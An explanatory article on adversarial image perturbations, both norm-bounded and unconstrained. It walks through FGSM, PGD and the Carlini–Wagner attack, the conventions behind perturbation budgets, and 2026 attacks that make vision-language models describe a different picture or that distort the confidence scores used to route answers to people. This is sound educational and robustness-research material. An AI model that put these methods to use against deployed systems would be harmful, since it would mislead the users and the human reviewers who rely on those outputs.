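# Unconstrained and norm-bounded adversarial perturbations: what it means for an altered image to look like the original

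## Images as numbers, model scores and adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a change that someone makes to an input, here mostly an image, to move a model's output towards what they want. In the best-known example, researchers added a faint pattern of numbers to a photograph of a panda. An image classifier (a program that assigns pictures to categories) then labelled it a gibbon, although people still see a panda. The unaltered photograph is called the source image, or the original. Such changes matter for security as well as for the study of vision. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a terminology from the US standards institute NIST, mentions altered stop signs that a classifier labelled as speed limit signs, and it still describes defence against such inputs as a problem that needs more research.

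Whether an altered image looks just like the original, as accounts of the subject often say it does, depends on how the attacker made it and what "looks like" means. Some attacks limit the size of the change, while others raise a model's score as high as possible and accept whatever image results. Explaining both points requires a little notation.

### An image as a list of numbers

A digital image is a grid of numbers. In the usual 8-bit format, each number runs from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and a colour image has three grids, one for red, one for green and one for blue (Birchfield, 2026, *Introduction to Computer Vision*). Dividing by 255 puts every value between 0 and 1. Listing the values in a fixed order gives a vector x with d entries. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has d = 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072, and one of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for classifiers, has d = 150,528.

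Every possible picture of a given size is therefore a point in a d-dimensional box whose sides run from 0 to 1, and altering a picture means moving the point. Points outside the box are not valid pictures. In Birchfield's example, adding 80 to a pixel value of 220 gives 300, which does not fit into 8 bits, and careless code wraps it round to 44, making the pixel darker. Image software normally caps the value at 255 instead. Attacks also keep pixel values within the allowed range, and for some attacks this is the only limit.

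### Scores, probabilities and gradients

A classifier turns the list of pixel values into one score for each category. Stanford CS231n's *Image Classification* (2025), a set of lecture slides, works through a toy example with a four-pixel grey image whose values are 56, 231, 24 and 2. To get the cat score, the classifier multiplies these by the weights 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0, then adds the results and a constant of 1.1, which gives −96.8. The dog score uses other weights and comes to 437.9, so the classifier ranks dog above cat. A deep neural network computes its final scores in much the same way, but it first passes the pixel values through many layers of nonlinear calculation.

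The raw scores are called logits and can be any size, positive or negative. A function called the softmax converts them into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each logit, then dividing each result by the total. In a second example from the slides, a photograph of a cat gets a logit of 3.2 for cat and logits of 5.1 and −1.7 for two wrong categories. The exponentials are 24.5, 164.0 and 0.18, and the probabilities are 0.13, 0.87 and almost zero, so the classifier gets the picture wrong. A loss measures how wrong it is with a single number. The usual loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability of the correct category, here −log 0.13 = 2.04. It is 0 when that probability is 1, and it has no upper limit.

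An attacker wants to know which pixel values to change, and in which direction. For the four-pixel classifier the weights give the answer directly: brightening the last pixel by one level raises the cat score by 2.0, and brightening the second lowers it by 0.5. A deep network has no such fixed list of weights, but it has a local equivalent. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, wrote the score of a category c near a particular image I₀ as approximately linear:

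S_c(I) ≈ wᵀI + b, where w is the derivative of S_c with respect to the image, taken at I₀.

This w is the gradient. For each pixel value, it has an entry that gives the rate at which the score rises as that value rises. One backward pass through the network computes every entry. Engineers use nearly the same calculation to train networks, but they adjust the weights instead of the image. The approximation is good only close to I₀, so moving the image a long way requires taking many steps and recalculating the gradient along the way.

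An attack's target score is the number it tries to raise or lower. It may be a logit, a probability, a loss, or the output of another kind of model, such as a predicted rating of how much people will like a picture. The choice affects the outcome. Simonyan and colleagues, who were making pictures to show what a network had learned, used the logit because a category's probability can rise just because the other categories' scores fall.

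### What the attacker aims at and knows

The altered image is x′ = x + δ, where the perturbation δ is a list of d changes. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the wrong category in advance, such as "gibbon" for an image of a panda. In an untargeted attack, any wrong category will do. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, point out that an attacker can always carry out an untargeted attack by running a targeted attack for each wrong category and keeping the result closest to the original image.

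White-box access means that the attacker has the model's architecture and all its weights, and can calculate gradients exactly. Researchers make this assumption, which is generous to the attacker, to test a model against the worst case. Attackers who can only submit images and read the answers can estimate the gradient from repeated queries, or build the perturbation on a substitute model and hope that it also works on the real one. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent query methods typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries.

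### Three ways to measure a change

To call a perturbation small one needs a measure of size, and the usual measures are the L-p norms. For a change δ with entries δ₁, δ₂ and so on, the L-p norm is

‖δ‖ₚ = (|δ₁|ᵖ + |δ₂|ᵖ + … )^(1/p).

With p = 2 this is ordinary Euclidean length. As p grows without limit, the largest entry dominates, which gives the L-infinity norm, the largest change to any single value. The L-0 norm counts the values that have changed, though it does not fit the formula and is not strictly a norm. Carlini and Wagner count a colour pixel once even if all three of its values change, so published L-0 figures are not always comparable.

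Take the four-pixel image again, and suppose that an attacker raises the first value by 3 levels and lowers the second by 4:

- L-0: two values changed, so the norm is 2.
- L-2: √(3² + 4²) = 5 levels, or 5/255 ≈ 0.020 on the scale from 0 to 1.
- L-infinity: the largest change is 4 levels, or 4/255 ≈ 0.016.

The cat score rises by 0.2 × 3 + 0.5 × 4 = 2.6. An attacker who may change every value by up to 4 levels can raise the score much more by changing all four values by the full 4 levels, each in the direction given by the sign of its weight. The score then rises by 4 × (0.2 + 0.5 + 0.1 + 2.0) = 11.2, and the L-infinity norm is still 4.

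*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes adversarial examples to the way many tiny changes add up in a linear score. If the score depends on n values with weights of average size m, and each value may move by ε, the score can move by εmn. The L-infinity norm of the change stays at ε however large n is. A 224 by 224 image has 49 times as many values as a 32 by 32 one, so with weights of the same average size, its score can move 49 times as far. Random noise of the same size has no such effect on average, because its positive and negative contributions cancel. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues used their panda example to argue that they are close enough to linear for the same reasoning to apply.

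They preferred the L-infinity norm because an 8-bit file cannot record differences finer than 1/255 of the range, and a sensible classifier should give the same answer when the change to every value is too small for the file to record. The panda's perturbation was 0.007 on the scale of the network's inputs, which corresponds to the smallest step of an 8-bit image. Goodfellow wrote in a later article, *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, that it was too small to alter the 8-bit version of the picture that was printed, so the two published pandas are identical.

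Most cases are less clear, and different norms can rank the same two changes in opposite orders. Brightening every value of a 224 by 224 image by one level, which nobody is likely to notice, gives an L-0 norm of 150,528, an L-2 norm of about 1.52 and an L-infinity norm of about 0.004. Turning a single black pixel white instead gives an L-0 norm of 3 and an L-infinity norm of 1, the largest possible, while the L-2 norm is similar, at 1.73. Carlini and Wagner accepted all three norms as reasonable approximations of human judgement but said that none matches it perfectly.

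### The discovery of 2013 and the reason for invisibility

People were fooling classifiers well before deep learning. Vassilev and colleagues trace the early known instances to work by Kearns and Li in 1988, followed in 2004 by two papers that showed adversarial examples for the linear classifiers in spam filters. In 2013 two groups, one around Battista Biggio and the other around Christian Szegedy, independently used gradients to search for inputs that a model would get wrong. Szegedy's group worked on deep networks for image recognition. Given a photograph and a wrong category, they looked for an image as close as possible to the photograph in L-2 distance that the network would put into that category. Such images were easy to find. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, people could not tell them from the originals by eye, as Goodfellow and colleagues recount, and many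 also fooled networks with a different design or different training data. The group's paper, *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, was runner-up for the first test-of-time award of a leading machine-learning conference, according to NYU's *Runner up for test-of-time award at ICLR '24*.

Szegedy's group reasoned that a small change to a picture cannot change what kind of object it shows, so a network that recognises objects should keep its answer. Making the change invisible ensured that the original label was still correct, without anyone having to judge what the altered picture showed, so any new answer from the network was a mistake.

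An altered picture that no one can tell from the original has the same correct label, but a picture can also keep its correct label after changes that anyone would notice. Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, separates these two conditions. Let x be the original picture, x′ the altered one, f the model's answer, g the correct answer and D a distance. Under the usual definition, an adversarial example is an x′ with D(x, x′) < ε that the model gets wrong. Borji's broader definition requires g(x′) = g(x) and f(x′) ≠ g(x) but sets no limit on distance, so it covers rotation and blur as well as faint noise. He also notes that L-p norms can be a poor measure of what people see. A slight shift of the whole picture is nearly impossible to notice, yet it can produce a large norm because most pixels now hold a value that belonged to a neighbour.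 A change with a small norm can remove an edge that matters.

### One photograph, five questions

Suppose a seller photographs a bicycle, and someone alters the photograph to raise the rating a model gives it. The alteration darkens the saddle by lowering every value in a patch of 20 by 30 pixels by 0.3. The shading is clean, and the rest of the 224 by 224 image is unchanged. Saying that the altered image looks like the original could mean any of five things.

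1. *Can a person see a difference?* With the two pictures side by side, almost certainly.
2. *Would people name the same object?* Yes, it is still a bicycle.
3. *Is a computed distance small?* By the L-0 norm, perhaps: 1,800 values have changed, about 1.2 per cent of them. The L-infinity norm is 0.3, some 76 times that of the one-level brightening above, and the L-2 norm is about 12.7, some eight times as large.
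4. *Does it look edited when seen alone?* Probably not, since bicycles with dark saddles are common.
5. *Does it show the same item?* A buyer who turns up to find a tan saddle may well say no.

Other alterations give different patterns of answers. Coarse coloured speckle over the whole frame is easy to see and looks like tampering, but the picture still shows the same bicycle with its tan saddle. Shifting the original photograph sideways by one pixel increases the computed distance but doesn't change the item, its name or how natural it looks. A photograph of a second bicycle of the same model, parked in the same spot, could pass every test except the last.

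## Norm-bounded attacks: an explicit limit on the change

In a norm-bounded attack, the attacker first chooses an L-p norm and a budget ε, the largest distance allowed between the altered image and the original under that norm. The attacker then looks for the most damaging image within that distance. Two related kinds of attack also take distance into account, but without setting a limit in advance.

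### Limiting, minimising or pricing the change

Let J be the target score, with its sign chosen so that the attacker wants it to be high. The bounded problem is

maximise J(x + δ) subject to ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε and 0 ≤ xᵢ + δᵢ ≤ 1 for every i.

In a norm-bounded attack, the attacker limits the distance from the original image to ε and makes the score as high as possible within that limit. Researchers usually report the share of images on which the attack succeeds at a given ε.

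In a minimum-norm attack, the attacker fixes the outcome instead, for example a wrong label t, and searches for the smallest change that produces it. With C for the classifier's answer, the problem is

minimise ‖δ‖ₚ subject to C(x + δ) = t and 0 ≤ xᵢ + δᵢ ≤ 1 for every i.

In 2013, Szegedy's group posed the problem as finding the smallest change that fools the model. That change is not guaranteed to be small, and if the model is hard to fool, the change may be easy to see.

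A penalised attack puts a price λ on distance:

maximise J(x + δ) − λ‖δ‖ₚ subject to 0 ≤ xᵢ + δᵢ ≤ 1 for every i.

The optimization moves the image further from the original as long as the gain in score exceeds the penalty for the extra distance. The final distance therefore depends on the model as well as on λ. At λ = 0, only the valid range of pixel values limits the change.

### What a budget buys when the score is linear

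Suppose that the score is w·x, the sum of the pixel values multiplied by their weights. A change δ then raises it by w·δ. If no entry of δ is larger than ε in size,

w·δ ≤ |w₁||δ₁| + … + |w_d||δ_d| ≤ ε(|w₁| + … + |w_d|) = ε‖w‖₁.

The attacker reaches this ceiling by setting each δᵢ to ε times the sign of wᵢ. If the limit is an L-2 norm of r, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

w·δ ≤ ‖w‖₂‖δ‖₂ ≤ r‖w‖₂,

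and the best change points along the weights: δ = r·w/‖w‖₂. Both results assume that no pixel value runs into 0 or 1 on the way.

For the four-pixel classifier's cat score, ‖w‖₁ = 2.8 and ‖w‖₂ ≈ 2.07. Changing every value by 4 levels, which raised that score by 11.2, has an L-2 length of 8 levels. With an L-2 budget of 8 levels, an attacker can raise the score by 8 × 2.07 ≈ 16.6 by moving the last pixel 7.7 levels and the others by less than 2. An attacker therefore tends to spread a faint change over the whole image under an L-infinity budget, but to concentrate it on the values that affect the score most under an L-2 budget.

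The same formulas solve the other two problems. To raise the score by g, an attacker needs a limit of at least g/‖w‖₁ on the change to each value, or at least g/‖w‖₂ on the L-2 length of the whole change. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) applies this to a classifier that answers according to the sign of w·x. Changing every value by 2|w·x|/‖w‖₁, in the direction that pushes the score towards the opposite sign, turns w·x into −w·x, and half that change is enough to reach the boundary between the two answers. In a penalised attack with weight λ on the squared L-2 length, the best change is w/(2λ), so the image moves further when the model's scores are steeper and λ is the same.

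Tiny changes add up because ‖w‖₁ has one term for every pixel value. Random noise that moves each value up or down by ε typically shifts the score by about ε‖w‖₂. If all d weights have the same size, a change that follows their signs has √d times the effect of the noise. That is 55 times for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels and 388 times for one of 224 by 224.

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and it misclassified 1.6 per cent of the test images. When they moved each pixel value up or down by 0.25, whichever made an error more likely, it misclassified 99 per cent. They also trained a small neural network on digits with random noise to protect it, but it still misclassified 86 to 90 per cent of adversarial digits, about as many as a network without that training. A network trained on adversarial digits misclassified only 17.9 per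 cent of them.

For a fixed limit ε on the change to each value, the total distance an image can move also grows with its dimension d. If every value changes by ε, the L-2 length of the change is ε√d. A limit of 8/255 therefore allows a length of up to 1.74 for a 32 by 32 colour image (d = 3,072) and up to 12.2 for a 224 by 224 one (d = 150,528). Darkening the bicycle's saddle produced a length of about 12.7, close to the limit for the larger image, although its largest change to any value was nearly ten times 8/255.

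### The fast gradient sign method

For a deep network, Goodfellow and colleagues put the gradient of the loss in place of w and used the same best change:

x′ = x + ε·sign(∇J(x)).

They called this the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. It needs one backward pass to find the gradient, then takes a single step. It never measures a distance because the formula fixes the size of the step. Every value with a non-zero gradient moves by exactly ε, unless clipping to the valid range shortens the move. The attack therefore makes the full change allowed even on images where a smaller one would have been enough.

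FGSM would be the best possible attack if the loss were linear throughout the allowed region, but the evidence for such linearity is mixed. Carlini and Wagner drew straight lines from original images to their own adversarial versions and found that the wrong category's logit rose almost in proportion to distance, with a correlation above 0.9. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019), however, examined networks whose scores consist of many joined linear pieces, and found more non-linearity in the FGSM direction than in random directions. Both findings could hold, since a line may cross many pieces whose slopes differ only slightly. But an attacker who calculates the gradient only once, at the original image, cannot adjust to any changes in slope farther along the line.

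### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, deals with the bends by taking smaller steps and recalculating the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard form of the bounded attack. With an L-infinity budget it works as follows:

1. Start from a random point within ε of the original image.
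2. Calculate the gradient there and move every value by a step α in the direction of its sign.
3. Return any value that has gone more than ε from its original to the edge of the allowed interval, and clip it to the valid range.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.

The third step, the projection, keeps the change within the budget. With an L-2 budget, it shrinks the whole change to length r if the change is longer than r. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 colour photographs in ten categories, Mądry and colleagues allowed each value to change by up to 8 levels and took 7 steps of 2 levels each, so without projection a value could have moved 14 levels.

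The extra steps made the attack much stronger. In 2017 their most resistant CIFAR-10 network, trained on PGD images, labelled 87.3 per cent of unaltered test images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 56.1 per cent under FGSM and 45.8 per cent under 20 steps of PGD at the same budget, so testing with FGSM alone would have overstated its robustness by about ten points. To check whether PGD was missing much more damaging changes, they restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses were very similar. They took this as evidence that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better, but accepted that isolated worse cases could exist.

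### The Carlini–Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner worked on the minimum-norm problem: finding the closest image that a network would put into a chosen category t. The condition C(x + δ) = t is either true or false, so it gives an optimiser no slope to follow. They replaced it with a function of the logits Z,

f(x′) = max(largest Z_i(x′) with i ≠ t, minus Z_t(x′); −κ),

and minimised ‖δ‖₂² + c·f(x + δ). With κ = 0, f measures how far the chosen category trails the strongest rival, and it is 0 once that category leads. From then on only the distance term matters, and it pulls the image back towards the original. A larger κ makes the attack continue until the chosen category leads by κ, which requires more distance.

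The attack thus penalizes distance but does not cap it. The constant c multiplies the score term, so a large c gives distance less relative weight, as a small λ does. In tests on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, attacks with c below 0.1 rarely succeeded, while those with c above 1 always succeeded but changed the image more than necessary. Carlini and Wagner therefore searched for the smallest c that worked, trying 20 values per image with 10,000 gradient steps for each.

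The choice of score function also changed the distance. The usual classification loss had a gradient of about one millionth near the original image and about one half near the closest adversarial example. A value of c large enough to start changing the image was therefore far too large near the adversarial example, and the search overshot. The best and worst of the seven score functions tested differed by a factor of three in the quality of the result.

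To keep pixel values valid, they wrote each one as x′ᵢ = ½(tanh(vᵢ) + 1) and optimised vᵢ, which can be any number. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, x′ᵢ always lies between 0 and 1. This substitution does not control how far the altered image is from the original.

Saving the image can also undo an attack, because the optimiser treats pixel values as continuous but an 8-bit file holds only whole levels. Rounding rarely affects an FGSM attack with ε = 0.1, which moves values by about 25 levels. Carlini and Wagner's changes were often so small that rounding could undo them, and when it did, they adjusted one value at a time until the attack worked again. In their most extreme case, they made an ImageNet classifier mislabel images by changing only the lowest bit of each value.

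### Where 8/255 and 4/255 came from

The usual budgets are based mostly on precedent. Goodfellow and colleagues used their 8-bit argument to justify a change of one level on ImageNet, but they used much larger budgets on other datasets. On MNIST they allowed 0.25, reasoning that each pixel records either ink or no ink and that people can still read the altered digits. On CIFAR-10 they allowed 0.1 on rescaled pixel values and gave no comparable argument.

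Budgets for ImageNet grew in 2016. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) tested changes of 2 to 128 levels on 50,000 photographs, then limited them to 16 or fewer. The paper's reasons were that people see such changes only as slight noise, if at all, and that they already cause many errors. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) trained networks with a different budget for each image, between 0 and 16 levels, because networks trained at a single ε became robust only to that ε.

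Mądry and colleagues used 8 levels for CIFAR-10 the following year. They wanted the set of allowed changes to capture perceptual similarity. They described the L-infinity ball as a natural choice that others had already studied, and called for research on fuller notions of similarity. They gave no reason for the number 8, but noted that large budgets make the problem meaningless, because an attacker who may change every value by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into the same uniform grey.

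Some later papers chose other bounds or tried to estimate when a change becomes too large. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) used 4/255 for CIFAR-10 and warned that changes of about 32 levels could alter the true category. *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) put the limit of visibility on CIFAR-10 at 16 levels and the limit of recognisability at 30, with a few example images as support.

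For ImageNet, an L-infinity budget of 4/255 became common. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023) applies it to 5,000 images selected by RobustBench, a public benchmark, alongside an L-2 budget of 2. The two budgets allow very different changes. Changing every value of a 224 by 224 image by 4/255 gives an L-2 length of 6.1, three times the L-2 budget. Turning one black pixel white gives an L-2 length of 1.73, which is within the L-2 budget but exceeds the L-infinity budget.

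The convention is still in use. *SORA* (2026), a paper on faster training against attacks, uses 8/255 for most of its image collections, "similar to all previous works", and 3/255 for greyscale pictures of tissue, so that the change stays imperceptible and does not accidentally alter the correct label. Following precedent makes sense when comparing models, because success rates at different budgets are not comparable. But precedent is not evidence of what people can see, and experiments with observers are needed to establish that.

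### Bounded attacks on vision-language models in 2026

A vision-language model takes an image and a question and answers in text, so an attacker can aim for more than a wrong label. In *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026) tried to make such models describe a different picture. These models convert each region of an image into a list of numbers, called a token, for their language component to use. The attack altered a source photograph, say of a dog, until its tokens resembled those of a target photograph, say of a cat, region by region. The researchers had full access to the models and wrote the change as δ = ε·tanh(v), so that no pixel value could change by more than ε, however large v became. Carlini and Wagner's tanh formula had enforced only the valid pixel range.

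A replacement counted as complete if the model named the target as the main object, confirmed that it was present and denied that the source object was there. For each of two Qwen models, the table gives the percentage of 469 image pairs that met this standard and the percentage on which the model at least confirmed that the target was present.

| Budget | Qwen3-VL: complete replacement | Qwen3-VL: target confirmed | Qwen2.5-VL: complete replacement | Qwen2.5-VL: target confirmed |
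|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 8.7 | 35.0 | 6.8 | 38.8 |
| 4/255 | 38.2 | 80.6 | 33.0 | 79.5 |
| 8/255 | 64.4 | 98.3 | 66.1 | 96.4 |

The descriptions mixed details from both pictures in many of the incomplete cases and some of the complete ones. In one example, Qwen3-VL described the target's tabby cat lying on the source's sunlit steps. On video, changing each pixel value by at most one level was enough for complete replacement in 35.9 per cent of 128 pairs.

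An older type of attack, which optimises the wording of the model's answer, stayed at around 24 per cent on images as the budget rose from 4/255 to 16/255. A model's good performance at a small budget can therefore mean that the attack was weak, as it did with FGSM in 2017. The results of Zhang and colleagues are also limited, because their perturbations did not have to survive compression or resizing, and another language model judged the answers without a check against human judgement.

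Attackers without access to the model generally allow themselves a larger budget. Kwak, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stage-wise Attention-Guided Region Sequencing for Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models*, built perturbations on three openly available image models and tested them on fourteen vision-language models with a budget of 16/255. By their measure, which compares the model's caption with the attacker's target text, the attack succeeded on 43 per cent of images with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 12 per cent with GPT-5.6 Luna. These rates can't be compared directly with the Qwen results because the measures differ too much. The typical change can also be much smaller than the budget. In this study, the average change in pixel values was 0.027, about 43 per cent of what the budget allowed.

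Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, changed the confidence scores attached to models' answers without changing the answers. Some systems use such scores to decide whether to accept an answer or pass the question to a person. The researchers ran PGD with a budget of 8/255 on four vision-language models and three sets of questions, and rejected any image that changed the answer by a single character or more. They lowered the confidence scores of correct answers and raised those of wrong ones.

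They measured the effect as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than chance. They tested seven ways of reading confidence from each model. Before the attack, the median across the seven was between 0.72 and 0.83, depending on the model and the questions. After the attack, the median was 0.09 or lower in every case, and 83 of the 84 combinations of method, model and questions fell below 0.5. These figures assume an attacker who knows which answers are correct. Without that knowledge, an attacker still pushed both of the methods tested this way below 0.5.

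The same researchers checked 120,000 of their images, stored as 8-bit files, and found none with a change larger than the 8/255 budget or an invalid pixel value. Rounding cannot push a change past 8/255 because that budget is a whole number of levels. A budget of 0.01 is 2.55 levels, so rounding a full-sized change to 3 levels would exceed it.

The audit also found that 7,370 of the stored images, 6.1 per cent, were identical to their originals. For 328 of these, the search had found no harmful change that preserved the answer, so the researchers kept the clean image. In the other 7,042, the attack had produced a change that disappeared when they saved the file. In most of the remaining images, the largest change was close to the limit of 0.0314, averaging between 0.0298 and 0.0308 across the models and question sets. Khanmohammadi and colleagues called the perturbations small but did not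 claim they were invisible, since close inspection revealed some of them.

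## Attacks with no limit: how far the image moves when only the score counts

An unconstrained attack optimises the target score and accepts any valid image as the result. With z for the altered image, the problem is

maximise J(z) subject to 0 ≤ zᵢ ≤ 1 for every i.

When an attack has no limit, the source image x does not appear in the problem. Papers on attacks usually write the altered image as x + δ and search for δ, as *Dynamically Sampled Nonlocal Gradients for Stronger Adversarial Attacks* (2020) does. But if δ is free, x + δ can be any valid image, so searching for δ is the same as searching over all valid images.

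The source image is therefore only the starting point of the search. With a linear score, the highest-scoring image is the same wherever the search starts. The four-pixel classifier's cat score has the weights 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0, so the highest-scoring image has 0 as its second value and 255 everywhere else. It scores 587.6, against −96.8 for the original. A deep network's score can have many separate peaks, so two photographs may lead to two different results. But no term in the objective keeps either result close to its photograph, and how far the image moves depends on how the attacker runs the search.

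### Step size and number of steps

Suppose each step moves every pixel value by a, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. After T steps, no value can be more than aT from its original, so the attack has an implicit L-infinity limit of aT even if the attacker declared no budget. With steps of 1/255, eight steps stay within 8/255, a standard budget for bounded attacks. In 255 steps, a black value can become white, so a run of 500 steps can reach any valid image.

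Some bounded attacks rely on the same arithmetic. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) gives two ways to keep the change within ε: clipping the image back after each step, or setting the step size to ε/T, where T is the number of steps. Ten steps of 0.8 levels from the original image therefore give the same result whether the attacker calls the attack bounded by 8/255 or unconstrained. Knowing that an attack is unconstrained tells a reader little about how far the image moves without the step size and the number of steps.

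A value reaches the limit aT only if all its steps go in the same direction. If its gradient changed sign at random, 500 steps of one level would typically leave it about √500 ≈ 22 levels from its start. Steps in unrelated directions also add up slowly. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) describes an attack that needs no gradients. It tries one direction at a time, each at right angles to all the earlier ones, and keeps a step of length ε only if the model's output moves toward the attacker's goal. By Pythagoras' theorem, the L-2 length of the change after T steps is at most ε√T, so taking four times as many steps only doubles this limit.

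Without a budget, thousands of steps of ordinary size could take the image anywhere in the valid range, whereas a declared budget keeps it within the limit however many steps the attack takes. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) describes running thousands of PGD iterations per image as current best practice for testing a model under an L-infinity budget. Some of these runs end up in a cycle, and stopping them when the cycle was detected saved much of the computation and gave exactly the same estimate of robustness.

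### Early stopping as a price on distance

Plain gradient ascent moves the image by h times the gradient, so steep directions get longer steps. For a linear score w·x the gradient is w everywhere. Each step adds hw, and after T steps the change is

δ = hTw.

Under the earlier formula for penalised attacks, a penalty of (λ/2)‖δ‖₂² gives the change w/λ. This equals the change after T steps when λ = 1/(hT), so stopping after T steps is equivalent to penalising the squared L-2 distance with that λ. Doubling the number of steps halves the equivalent λ.

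For the four-pixel image, with values in levels, let h = 0.5 and T = 8. Then hT = 4, and the four values change by 0.8, −2, 0.4 and 8 levels. The change has an L-2 length of 8.3 levels and raises the cat score by 17.2. A penalised attack with λ = 1/4 would produce the same image, as would a bounded attack with an L-2 budget of 8.3 levels.

In a deep network the gradient changes as the image moves, so the match is only approximate. The total change is h times the sum of the gradients at the points along the way. A penalised attack settles where δ = hT∇J(x + δ), which involves only the gradient at its final point. The two changes are equal if the gradient stays constant, and they can differ more as the gradient varies more.

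Statisticians and machine-learning researchers have studied the difference for decades in model training, where the parameters change instead of the pixel values. Stopping early keeps the parameters close to where they started, which can prevent overfitting. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018), in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, trace the idea back to work on inverse problems in 1974 and on neural networks in 1989. Most of these results assume that the parameters start at zero, but *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression* (2020) points out that the same reasoning works from any starting point if the penalty measures distance from that point. In an attack, the starting point is the source image.

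Ali and colleagues analysed least squares, where the objective has a constant curvature s along each of a set of directions. For an attacker, this would be a score shaped like a smooth hill. With infinitely small steps and a total time t, which corresponds to hT, a stopped run covers a fraction 1 − e^(−ts) of the way to the peak along a direction with curvature s. A penalised solution with λ = 1/t covers ts/(1 + ts). The two fractions are close when ts is 0.1, at 9.5 and 9.1 per cent, but the stopped run is well ahead when ts is 1, at 63 against 50 per cent, and when ts is 5, at 99 against 83 per cent. An exact match requires a penalty whose strength varies by direction. Even so, Ali and colleagues proved that the expected squared error of the stopped estimate is never more than 1.69 times that of the penalised one.

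*Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) proves a looser but more general result, which holds for every smooth, convex (bowl-shaped) loss if the steps are small enough. When λ = 1/(hT), the stopped and penalised changes point in directions at most 45 degrees apart, and the stopped change is between 0.585 and 3.415 times as long as the penalised one. An attacker climbs instead of descending, so the equivalent condition is a dome-shaped score. The scores of deep networks are not dome-shaped in general, so even this looser guarantee doesn't carry over to image attacks.

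*Canonical Regularisation of Wide Feature-Learning Neural Networks* (2026) gives an exact result that does not require the score to be shaped like a bowl or a dome. With infinitely small steps, early stopping is equivalent to a penalty on the squared length of the path travelled. If the score is linear, the path is straight and its length equals the distance from the start, so the penalty is on the squared L2 distance. A winding path is longer than that distance, so an image can travel a long way yet finish close to its source.

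### Adam's step size

Many attacks use Adam (Kingma and Ba, 2014), an optimiser for training networks. For each value it adjusts, Adam keeps a running average m of recent gradients and a running average v of their squares, then moves the value by α·m/√v. If every gradient were 100 times as large, m and √v would both be 100 times as large, so the step would be the same. The step is usually no longer than about α. With the default settings it can reach about 3.2α, but only if the value's gradient was zero at every earlier step.

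So after T steps, Adam has normally moved each value by at most about αT. The default α is 0.001. With that default, on a scale from 0 to 1, it takes at least about 31 steps to move a value by 8/255 and 1,000 to move it from black to white.

With a linear score, m equals w and √v equals |w| at every step, so Adam moves every value by exactly α in the direction of its weight's sign. After T steps it has made the best possible change under an L-infinity budget of αT. Adam's implicit budget is therefore L-infinity, while plain gradient ascent's is L-2. On a deep network, Adam's steps also depend on how steady the gradients are. *Dissecting Adam* (Balles and Hennig, 2018) explains that the sign of the gradient sets the direction of each step and the gradient's relative variance sets its length. Near a peak the gradient keeps changing sign, so m shrinks and the steps become shorter.

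### One run, from first step to last

The four-pixel image is small enough to follow through a whole unconstrained run, here 500 sign steps of one level each. The cat score starts at −96.8 and rises by 2.8 for each level of L-infinity distance from the original. It is −74.4 after 8 levels and just above zero after 35. At 199 levels the score is 460.4 and the first pixel has reached 255, so the score then rises by only 2.6 per level. The second and third pixels reach their limits at 231 levels, after which only the fourth raises the score, by 2.0 per level. The fourth reaches its limit at 253 levels, with the score at 587.6, and the last 247 steps change nothing.

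Clipping pixel values to the valid range does end this run, but only once the image has the highest score of any image in that range. Under plain gradient ascent, Carlini and Wagner's tanh formula for pixel values makes the stop more gradual, because a value changes more slowly as it approaches 0 or 1.

Suppose the attacker only wants the classifier to choose "cat" over a single rival whose score stays at 0. The probability of "cat" passes one half at step 35 and is above 0.9999 by step 38. Most of the change to the image comes after the attack has succeeded. Over the next 215 steps, the largest change to any value grows from 38 levels to 253, while the probability rises by less than one ten-thousandth.

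On a real network the line need not be straight, although Carlini and Wagner found that it was nearly straight between original images and their adversarial versions. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, recommends plotting an attack's success rate against the size of the change and extending the graph until the rate reaches 100 per cent. For attacks without a bound, it recommends reporting the size of the change instead of the success rate. Such an attack may turn the picture into anything, so it is expected to succeed eventually.

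### Stopping at the first success or running on

Li, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *PGD-Imp*, measured how much smaller the change to an image is when the attack stops early. They attacked ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, on 1,000 photographs. With a budget of 2 levels, 100 steps of ordinary PGD succeeded on every image and produced changes with an average L-2 length of 2.44. When they stopped each run at its first success, the attack still succeeded on every image, but runs took about 10 steps on average and the average length fell to 1.60. When they also started with small steps and increased their size, the length fell to 0.86 and the attack succeeded on 99.9 per cent of images.
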